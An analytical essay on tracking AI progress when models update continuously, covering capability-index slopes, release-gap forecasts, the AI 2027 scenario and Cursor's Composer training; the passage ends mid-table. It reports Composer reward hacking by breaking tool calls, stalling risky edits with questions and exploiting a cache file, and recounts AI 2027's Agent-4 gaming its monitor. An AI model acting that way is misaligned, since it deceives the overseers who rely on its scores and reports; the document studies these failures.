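# Tracking the rate of AI progress when models are updated continuously

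## Versions, checkpoints and the rate of progress

Most of what outsiders know about the speed of AI progress comes from charts that plot models' test scores against their release dates. Each time a company releases a model under a new name, testers run it on standard tasks, and its score is added to the chart. Once there are enough points to draw a line, the slope of that line is the pace of progress.

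The routine has worked because companies have kept releasing new models, but this commercial practice may not last. Companies could start updating models daily without renaming them, or keep their strongest models for their own staff. AI systems could also take over much of the work of improving AI, in which case a lot might change between one product and the next. How much trackers would then lose depends on what a version is and on how much the calculation has relied on versions, which is less than one might think.

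### From training run to product

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train it, a developer has the model predict text or attempt tasks, computes which small changes to the weights would have given a better result, makes those changes, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Every so often, the training software saves a copy of the weights to disk. Each copy is called a checkpoint, whether or not the developer gives it a name. Engineers use checkpoints to resume training after a machine crashes and to compare the model at different points in training. A long training run produces many checkpoints, and each one is a model that somebody could run.

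The developer has to choose which checkpoint to turn into a product, because nothing in the mathematics marks one as finished. Its staff usually train the chosen checkpoint further so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests, and then they test it. The result is a version, which is a model state that the developer names and presents as a distinct product. Once it is released, customers can use it, and data centres serve it by running copies of the weights to answer requests.

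Customers hardly ever use a model's weights alone. They also get a harness, the software around the model (tools, memory, context management) that affects what it can do. Context management, which determines what parts of a long job the model can still see, can matter a lot. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it was tested on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one that let it keep its own reasoning from move to move. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model was the same both times. A provider can also use a second model to answer some queries. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics instead.

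Even so, a release is a convenient time to test a model. The developer has stopped changing the weights, at least for now, and anyone with an account can try the same product. The release has a known date, and the developer usually publishes scores that others can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines such scores with results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It rates only models with at least four results on benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring.

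Companies also measure progress when they release models. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a test the company gives every model it releases. The model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had, so the comparison between models is more informative than the individual figures. Anthropic could run the same test on any checkpoint, whether or not it was released.

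### Dividing a difference by a time

The rate of progress is the change in a stated measure of capability per unit of time. If a system scores $S_1$ on date $t_1$, and a system scores $S_2$ on a comparable test on a later date $t_2$, then

$$\text{rate of progress} = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Take the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks. In a dataset that Epoch AI drew on 1 September 2026, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has a score of 150.00, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has 162.48. The difference is 12.48 points and the gap is 306 days, so

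$$\frac{12.48}{306} \times 365 \approx 14.9 \text{ points per year}$$

The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch cautions that a slope on this scale means nothing by itself, but slopes can be compared with each other because the scale is linear. Epoch finds that the record score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024. The rate of progress therefore increased, which a high score alone would not show.

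The 14.9 figure is also less precise than its decimal suggests. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, which would put the rate between about 11 and 19 points a year. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch fixes the scale to it. The rate also depends on the choice of endpoints. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in 459 days, or about 19 a year. Extending Epoch's September trend line gives roughly 168 for that week, and 174 is almost exactly at the upper end of its 90% prediction interval. Progress may have sped up again, but Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point, and Epoch had meanwhile changed its statistical method, which moved scores by about a point on average.

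The rate of progress can be calculated without model names, because the rise from 150.00 to 162.48 and the dates of the two scores are enough to give 14.9 points a year. Those two models came from different companies, so no series of version numbers connected them. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice, at 130.00 in June 2024 and at 134.29 in October 2024. Anyone tracking progress by name would have recorded none, although the scores differ by 4.29 points over 124 days, or about 12.6 points a year. However, the interval around the October score is wide enough to include no change.

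Names help people look up which system got which score, but calculating a rate of progress requires comparable tests and accurate dates. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points because the harness changed between runs, so counting the difference as progress would imply a 37-point gain in no time. Epoch uses release dates, which show when the public got a model, not when the capability first existed. Anthropic's charts mark Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release. A constant delay before release shifts the whole trend line later without changing its slope, but if the delay grows or shrinks, the slope is wrong too.

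### Releases, updates, learning and self-improvement

When people say that models are "constantly improving" they may mean any of four things, and these can occur separately.

AI companies release new models frequently. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models in turn set the record on Epoch's index, one every seven or eight weeks on average. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its successor followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with the old one, test by test. Frequent releases give trackers more data points, but they are weak evidence about the pace of progress, since a company can ship small improvements often. On 18 November, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Google was still speeding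 up its releases with Gemini 4 Neon, and that the new model was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon.

A company can put a newer checkpoint behind an existing model name without telling anyone, and last week's score then describes a model that customers can no longer use. It can also change the harness without notice. OpenAI did announce one such change when it launched Astra, writing that a new way of keeping notes and searching earlier parts of a long session in Codex, its coding tool, would become Astra's default within weeks. A team of engineers retraining by hand could ship an unannounced update every day, without a model that learns from its users or an AI that does research.

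Continual learning is learning from new experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. Keeping those abilities is the hard part, because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. For example, an assistant with continual learning might pick up a firm's accounting conventions over a month of work there and still write French as well as it did on its first day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google was looking into models that would keep learning in everyday use after their training ended. Such a model would drift away from the checkpoint that testers had tried, possibly in a different direction for each customer. Its developer could still release one new version a year, and people could still do all the research behind it.

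Hassabis made the remark in an interview for Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, which gives "recursive self-improvement" as the technical name for models that learn as they go. But the term usually means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. The assistant that learns accounting doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't build a successor. A system that designs its successor, runs the experiments, trains it and hands the job over would meet it, even if no model in the chain learned anything after deployment and the company never released one of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the term more loosely, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Under that definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun.

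It had not on the stricter definition, at least by June 2026. Anthropic's essay is the fullest account of AI's role in building AI at that point, though the figures are the company's own. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments, but people still chose the goals.

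Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, against 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. At another 127 moments, where the human's move had been a strong one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the higher scores do not show that the models' judgement equals the researchers'. The essay says "We are not there yet" about the closed loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor unaided.

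AI systems have since become a little better at helping to develop AI. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though it still describes humans as central to the work. According to the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, it is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes this statement with some alarm.

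### Labelling, measuring, seeing

Any of these four could be happening at a company, alone or together, and each would cause trackers a different problem. For a given system, it helps to ask separately whether anyone can label it, whether anyone can measure its capability, and whether people outside the company can see the result.

A label has to identify one state of the system precisely enough that two testers know they tested the same thing. A product name may be enough, but a checkpoint's serial number and a timestamp are better when one name covers several states. Silent updates and continual learning prevent outsiders from identifying states this way, though the developer can still save and number a checkpoint at any time. Testers can also measure a rate of progress for a system with no stable name by running the same test every week and recording the scores and dates.

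Measurement can fail even when every model version is perfectly labelled. Once models solve nearly all of a test, their scores no longer distinguish the stronger ones, a problem testers call saturation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, works largely with public models that have names and release dates. Yet *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

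A developer may name a system and test it thoroughly without the public ever getting a data point to chart. OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra and then abandoned its planned rollout over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Missing points can distort the apparent trend as well as leave less data to support it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses METR's study of acceleration inside Anthropic and concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He argues that this reading no longer fits when Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart.

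## Two forecasts in which version labels stop being useful

In two forecasts, readers would learn very little from a chart of named releases. In one, companies release models so often that each new name may mark only a small change. In the other, a company makes two years of very fast progress under only four main names, because the model behind each name keeps changing.

### Cowen's shrinking gaps

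On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Three days later, Tyler Cowen argued in *An AI Breakthrough that Will Go Down in History* (2026) that the date mattered because AI had done much of the programming behind both models. Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), by the think tank FAI, quotes a similar claim from OpenAI that Codex was speeding up research projects across the company.

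Cowen sets out the forecast in *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Gaps of six months or even a year between models had been common, but OpenAI released a much more powerful Codex model 49 days after the previous one, which came out on 18 December 2025. If OpenAI can keep up this pace, he writes, we can easily get four major updates in a year. That estimate is cautious, since a release every 49 days would give seven.

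He then supposes that after one or two more updates the model will be able to update itself faster. By the third update of the year, the next might take only a month, and the latter part of the year could bring six monthly updates. He concludes that improvement might quite soon be five to ten times faster, with AI doing most of the programming.

Cowen also lists what would slow this down. AI systems will need human guidance for the foreseeable future, which caps the speed. A legal department may have to approve each release, somebody has to write a marketing plan, and people make the final decisions. Data pipelines, product integration and safety testing add delays, and energy and computing power are getting more expensive.

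Cowen doesn't discuss in the post how anyone would label or keep track of all these versions. Going from one update every six to twelve months to one a month means six to twelve times as many updates, which is suspiciously close to his "five to ten times" figure for improvement. He doesn't show how he got that figure. If he got it by counting updates, it is only right if each monthly update adds as much as the less frequent ones did.

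### What the gaps add up to

Suppose the first gap lasts $g$ days and each later gap is $r$ times as long as the one before, with $r$ less than 1. Then all the updates, however many there are, fit into

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r} \text{ days}$$

If the first gap is 60 days and each later gap is half the one before it, the gaps add up to 120 days. The first update arrives on day 60, the second on day 90 and the third on day 105. From the seventh gap onwards, each is shorter than a day, and the seventeenth lasts 79 seconds. Nobody can train and test a large model in 79 seconds, so the halving would have to stop at some point.

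The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, criticised Cowen for not taking this sum. In his view the series is finite and suggests a singularity in 2027, a point at which progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Cowen's own numbers don't lead there, because his gaps stop shrinking at a month. But if the gaps kept shrinking from the 56 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the series would end in 2027 with each gap only 8% to 14% shorter than the last.

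thezvi has a better objection to the list of brakes. A company can use a new model to build the next one without releasing it, so lawyers and marketing plans delay the release and need not delay the research. If he is right, a chart of releases could show an unhurried company while its internal models were improving faster and faster. His objection doesn't touch computing power, though, which internal research needs as much as anyone.

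To get a rate of progress, we also need the size of each gain. Let the first update add $d$ points on some capability scale, and let each later update add $s$ times as much as the one before. The average rate during the $n$-th gap is then

$$\text{rate}_n = \frac{d\,s^{\,n-1}}{g\,r^{\,n-1}} = \frac{d}{g}\left(\frac{s}{r}\right)^{n-1}$$

If gaps and gains both halve, $s/r$ is 1 and the rate never changes. The table starts with a gain of 2.4 points in 60 days, or 14.6 points a year, because this is close to the trend Epoch AI finds on its capability index.

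| Update | Gap (days) | Arrives on day | Points a year if every update adds 2.4 | Gain if gains halve too | Points a year if gains halve too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 29.2 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 15 | 105 | 58.4 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 112.5 | 116.8 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 119.1 | 934.4 | 0.04 | 14.6 |

Someone who sees only the release dates can't tell which of the two rates is correct. In the scenario where the gain per update halves, the company is releasing the same steady progress in smaller updates, which together add 4.8 points in 120 days.

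Some cases fall in between. If each update adds 80% as much as the last while the time between updates halves, progress accelerates, with the rate rising by 60% each time. Yet the total gain never exceeds $d/(1-s) = 2.4/0.2 = 12$ points. If each update adds only 40% as much as the last, the rate falls by a fifth with each release, even though the time between them still halves. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is an example of a small update.

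### OpenAI's calendar

The forecast about gaps is at least easy to check. These are OpenAI's main releases from just before Cowen's column to mid-November 2026.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
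| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

For one month the forecast fit the data, as the gap between releases halved from 56 days to 28. If the gap had kept halving, the whole infinite series of releases would have been over by 2 April, but the next gap was 49 days. The first three gaps average 44 days and the last three 69, so any trend is towards longer gaps, though six gaps is a small sample. The early halving also depends partly on counting GPT-5.3-Codex, which was available only in OpenAI's coding tool. Without it, the gaps are 84, 49, 77, 56 and 75 days, with no obvious direction.

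Cowen's modest claim did well, as OpenAI released four major updates in the seven months after his starting point. The monthly updates hadn't arrived by November, at least among the strongest models.

Monthly releases had arrived if cheaper models count. OpenAI's release list dates GPT-6 Sol and Luna to 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. With these included, the gaps after GPT-6 Astra are 19, 7, 27 and 22 days, all shorter than a month. However, OpenAI did not present the September models as more capable than Astra. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* recommends Astra for the most demanding work and describes the two new models as advances in cost efficiency. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. The lower price is progress for customers, but it wouldn't change a chart of the highest score to date.

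The time between releases also depends on which launch date is used. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 globally in ChatGPT on 7 October, 34 days after it launched Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after the Astra launch, but 41 days after the global rollout began. People can also underestimate the time between releases. thezvi put the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at less than two months, but Opus 4.5 came out in November, so the gap was at least 67 days.

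One of Cowen's brakes clearly did act. According to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), the November launch came less than two months after OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems. If OpenAI had released that model, the 75-day gap would have been two shorter ones. The model is missing from the chart because of a safety decision, so its absence isn't evidence of how fast OpenAI's research was going.

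Other people have tried to infer self-improvement from release dates. Ethan Mollick (2026), a business professor who writes about AI, argued in June that if AI can improve itself even a little, companies should ship models, products and harnesses faster. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the dates of model releases and found two labs speeding up and three not. Release dates are weak evidence either way, though, because a company can ship faster after hiring more people or splitting its product line, and more slowly because its models have become dangerous. OpenAI was also between releases when Mollick wrote, and that gap turned out to be the longest in the table.

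No public evidence shows a fivefold increase in the pace of improvement. Even with Claude Fable 5.2 included, the recent rate on Epoch AI's index is about 1.4 times the trend.

### *AI 2027* and the model that never finishes

The second forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), is a story that follows a fictional AI company called OpenBrain month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. They and their co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they describe their goal as predictive accuracy. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) to arrive, though their median dates were somewhat later.

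*AI 2027* says that OpenBrain "finishes training" Agent-1 in late 2025, but calls the phrase "a bit of a misnomer" because by then the company often replaces its models with newer versions, trained on extra data or partly retrained to fix a weakness. In early 2026 Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50%. By January 2027 the latest version, still called Agent-1, can double the pace of that work.

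In January 2027, OpenBrain is training Agent-2 almost continuously by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each day the company updates the weights, using data that the previous day's version generated, so there is never a finished version of Agent-2. By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights.

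In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February. They take one set of weights, a file of about three terabytes. OpenBrain keeps updating its own copy every day, while DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, later trains the stolen copy further. "Agent-2" now refers to at least two systems with different abilities, so an intelligence officer would want to know the date of the checkpoint as well as the name.

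Agent-3 gets its new name in March because of two changes in design. It can reason in long lists of numbers, which humans can't read, instead of in text. OpenBrain also has a better way of turning slow, compute-intensive reasoning into training data, which teaches the model to reach the same answers quickly. Agent-4 follows in September. It starts as a copy of Agent-3 and then goes through a much larger course of training, so its weights develop from Agent-3's, and at some point OpenBrain decides that the model deserves another name.

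AI 2027 therefore keeps version names to the end, and an Agent-5 is already being planned when the story splits into its two endings. I suspect any author would keep them, since a story needs characters. The names are also useful as labels for a design or a training programme, but they can't identify the system that somebody tested on a particular day. That would take a date or a checkpoint number.

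### What the progress multiplier counts

The authors track OpenBrain's speed with a number they call the AI R&D progress multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\text{time the progress would take without AI}}{\text{time it takes with AI}}$$

A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain gets 1.5 weeks' worth of ordinary research done in a week. The figure accounts for everything that takes time, such as waiting for experiments to run, but it covers only algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into capability. About half of AI progress comes from adding computing power, and in the scenario that half continues at its normal speed. At a multiplier of 10, one half of progress is ten times as fast and the other is unchanged, so the average overall speedup is 5.5. AI 2027 puts it at about five.

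| Date in the scenario | Model | Multiplier (algorithms only) | Overall speed-up, $(m+1)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

The multiplier rose from 4 to 25 while the model was called Agent-3, and only the last doubling, to 50, came with the change of name to Agent-4 in September. If a tracker had recorded one figure for each name, on the day the name first appeared, the record would read 1.5, 3, 4, 50, and the whole rise from 4 to 50 would seem to have come with Agent-4. Monthly measurements would have shown the earlier rise without any names.

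A high multiplier also doesn't imply unlimited progress, because it is a relative speed. In the paper's example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under human researchers, and automation then raises the multiplier to 100, so the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI researchers run out after 18 to 37 days, having made the same five to ten halvings. As with Cowen's gaps, the total gain can be finite even when progress is very fast.

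The multiplier would be hard to measure in a real company, since nobody observes how fast the company would have gone without AI. An increase in code output doesn't imply an equal increase in research speed, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes $0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625$ of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if coding were instant, the speed-up would be only 2. The eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported could therefore accompany quite a small multiplier. METR's study of acceleration inside Anthropic is an attempt to measure the multiplier more directly.

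### Who can still follow the research

OpenBrain's staff lose track of the AIs' work in stages. In April 2027 they need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so they use Agent-2 to help. By June most of them can't contribute anything useful, and some just watch the performance figures go up. The best researchers still have ideas worth trying, but the AIs often reply that they tested the idea thoroughly three weeks ago and it didn't look promising. Removing all the humans would still slow research by 50%.

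By September, the humans can barely follow the work. *AI 2027* compares them to a board of directors that hears about the company's work from the people doing it. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4, but it can't read Agent-4's internal reasoning any better than humans can read Agent-3's.

People at OpenBrain still have performance figures, so they can see that the system is improving long after they have stopped understanding why. But the figures may not be trustworthy, because Agent-4 can make itself look good to its overseer.

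Outsiders have a much harder time tracking progress. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and only a small group of staff and officials, along with spies, know what it can do. The company had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing. In July the public gets Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker relative of a model that has been in use for months. The public first hears of Agent-4 in October, from a leaked memo. Agent-3-mini is the only new model OpenBrain releases in 2027 before the story splits, so a chart of its releases would have only one point for the company's most eventful year.

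### How much gets lost in the loop

Nathan Lambert thinks that AI is already helping to improve AI, but that this won't lead to an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, he breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions: that the loop is closed, so models build more models; that it amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last; and that it keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, and progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential when we look back.

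Lambert argues, in part, that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set because that is a single number. But people don't always find a more accurate model more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without breaking anything. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the design of models, but says it never changed his job.

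He also doubts that thousands of agents are worth thousands of researchers. The copies are so alike that they tend to come up with the same solutions, and somebody has to give them work. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of three hundred tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share $p$ of a job can be divided among $n$ workers and the rest can't, the speed-up is

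$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

When 90% of the job can be divided, ten thousand workers make it just under ten times faster, and ten million workers can't make it more than ten times faster.

Finally, research needs computing power, and each company's leaders decide who gets it. Lambert thinks this slows improvement only slightly. It matters more to anyone who fears that AI systems will run billions of dollars' worth of experiments with no human involved.

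*AI 2027* already includes much of this friction in its scenario. Agent-3's copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold. By Amdahl's law, that is the speedup you would get if coding had been three quarters of the work and now took no time. Agent-4's 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold because they are so often short of computing power for experiments.

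Both sides accept diminishing returns but disagree about how severe they are. For a multiplier of 50, the part of research that AI can't speed up must be no more than 2% of the original work. Lambert thinks the intuition of a few top researchers and the time to run experiments will remain the bottleneck. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains that intuition into its models, along with the ability to work in groups of a thousand, once coding is fully automated and the company can produce training tasks easily. This is the weakest part of the scenario, because OpenBrain takes only months to train the skill that both sides consider hardest to train. Lambert's comparison to AutoML is also weak, because those older tools couldn't write code or read a paper.

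Evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks between March and October, which suggests that the description "too narrow" is becoming less accurate. But these tasks are still short, and people still chose what to work on.

### The authors' revisions

The dates in AI 2027 were always less certain than the title suggests. AI 2027 stated at the outset that the developments of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, and that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Its date for a superhuman coder rested partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. An update in July 2025 moved the median for that date a year and a half later, while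 keeping 2027 as a serious possibility. A correction in December replaced a graph because of a mistake in how its curve had been generated. It also added that Lifland's median at publication had been 2030 after he allowed for factors outside the model.

Some details of the scenario have nonetheless been fairly close. In late 2026, OpenBrain releases a model that costs a tenth as much as its flagship, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September at a fifth of Astra's price. In January 2027, OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 because of its dangers. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6.1 Astra a few months before that date, although it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra within two months. These matches are weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research, which is the scenario's most important claim. The scenario implies a multiplier approaching 2 for late 2026, and neither release dates nor the amount of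 code that companies write can confirm or refute that.

The daily updates could arrive well before the rest of the story. They need a steady supply of new training data and a quick way to test and install new weights, but not a superhuman coder. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, already updates its Composer model every few hours, more often than OpenBrain updates Agent-2.

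## Cursor's Composer, a model updated every few hours

Composer writes and edits code inside Cursor's programming tool. Between releases, Cursor has kept updating the model's weights with feedback from its users. The company has published a description of the method, one set of results and two cases in which the training went wrong. Over the same months it also released Composer 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in the ordinary way, so the daily updates can be compared with those releases.

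### Five hours from user to weights

Companies usually train coding models in simulation. They make copies of software projects, have the model attempt tasks in them and score the results automatically. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argued that the hardest thing to simulate is the person giving the instructions. Cursor therefore runs reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title) on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

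1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records what people do with the responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of these interactions.
3. A data pipeline turns the reactions into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits that the model makes.
4. The training software works out how to adjust all the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
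5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which allows at most 4.8 new checkpoints a day. Cursor keeps the cycle short because training Wednesday's checkpoint on reactions to Monday's would correct choices that Wednesday's might no longer make. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also need large batches, because users' reactions are noisy. For example, someone may delete a good edit because the plan changed.

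Moving the weights is easier than one might expect. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, explains that during training the company sent only the changes between one set of weights and the next. These changes came to a few gigabytes, for a model with about a trillion parameters. When Cursor tested checkpoints during that run, it fixed the versions of the app and its back end so the harness couldn't change between tests.

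Cursor can calculate a rate of progress between releases because it has dated checkpoints, a fixed harness and a test that it repeats every cycle, but its customers see only a model called Composer.

### What the A/B test found

Cursor A/B tested its updates to Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old one over the same period, then comparing the two groups. With the updates, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and responses arrived 10.3% faster.

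This is a good design for showing that an update caused a change, and it doesn't depend on version names. But the figures are the company's own, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, or say whether 2.28% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. All three figures also describe how the product behaves in use, which can improve without the model becoming more capable, for example if it answers faster but can't solve any new problems.

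The results can't give a rate of progress either, because calculating one requires two dates. Composer 1.5 had been out for 45 days when the post appeared, so the gain may have taken about six weeks. If it took one week, the rate was about six times as high. A single comparison also can't show whether the next six weeks of updates added as much, or whether the easy gains came first.

### When the training score rises and the model gets worse

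Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without producing the behavior the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not produce a negative reward.

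For example, suppose a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1. Suppose also that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

| Behaviour on hard tasks | Average training score | Share of all tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts them | 0.1 | 55% |
| Breaks the tool call, and Cursor discards the example | 0.8 | 45% |
| Breaks the tool call, and Cursor counts it as a failure | −0.1 | 45% |

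The training score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 while the model solves fewer tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken tool calls as negative examples, so in the last row, breaking the call scores worse than trying the task.

In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often a good idea, so nothing looked wrong in any single conversation. But the incentive to ask never reversed, and left alone it would have steeply reduced the share of responses containing edits. Cursor noticed because it was tracking that share over time, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

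A standard test might not have caught this. *Composer 2 Technical Report* includes a test that checks whether the model leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question, and a model that had come to edit too rarely could score very well on it.

The same habit could also inflate the main result of the A/B test. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are safe and users keep 90% of the edits, while the other 40 are risky and users keep half. Users then keep 74 edits. If the model instead asks a question in all 40 risky cases, users keep 54 of 60 edits, and the persistence rate rises from 74% to 90% even though users get less done. There is no evidence that this happened in Cursor's test, but the persistence rate would be more informative if it were reported with the number of edits.

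Jackson and colleagues are fairly relaxed about reward hacking because real users who are trying to get something done will complain about it, whereas in simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore works as a bug report. They say this depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it didn't in either of their cases.

Monitoring can also catch more in simulated training than they suggest. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature. Cursor caught this through monitoring.

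### What the version numbers stood for

Cursor went on naming versions while the checkpoints came and went.

| Version | Released | What was new in training | CursorBench 3 | CursorBench 3.1 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | Late 2025 | | 38.0 | | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 9 February 2026 | 20 times as much reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model | 44.2 | | 47.9 |
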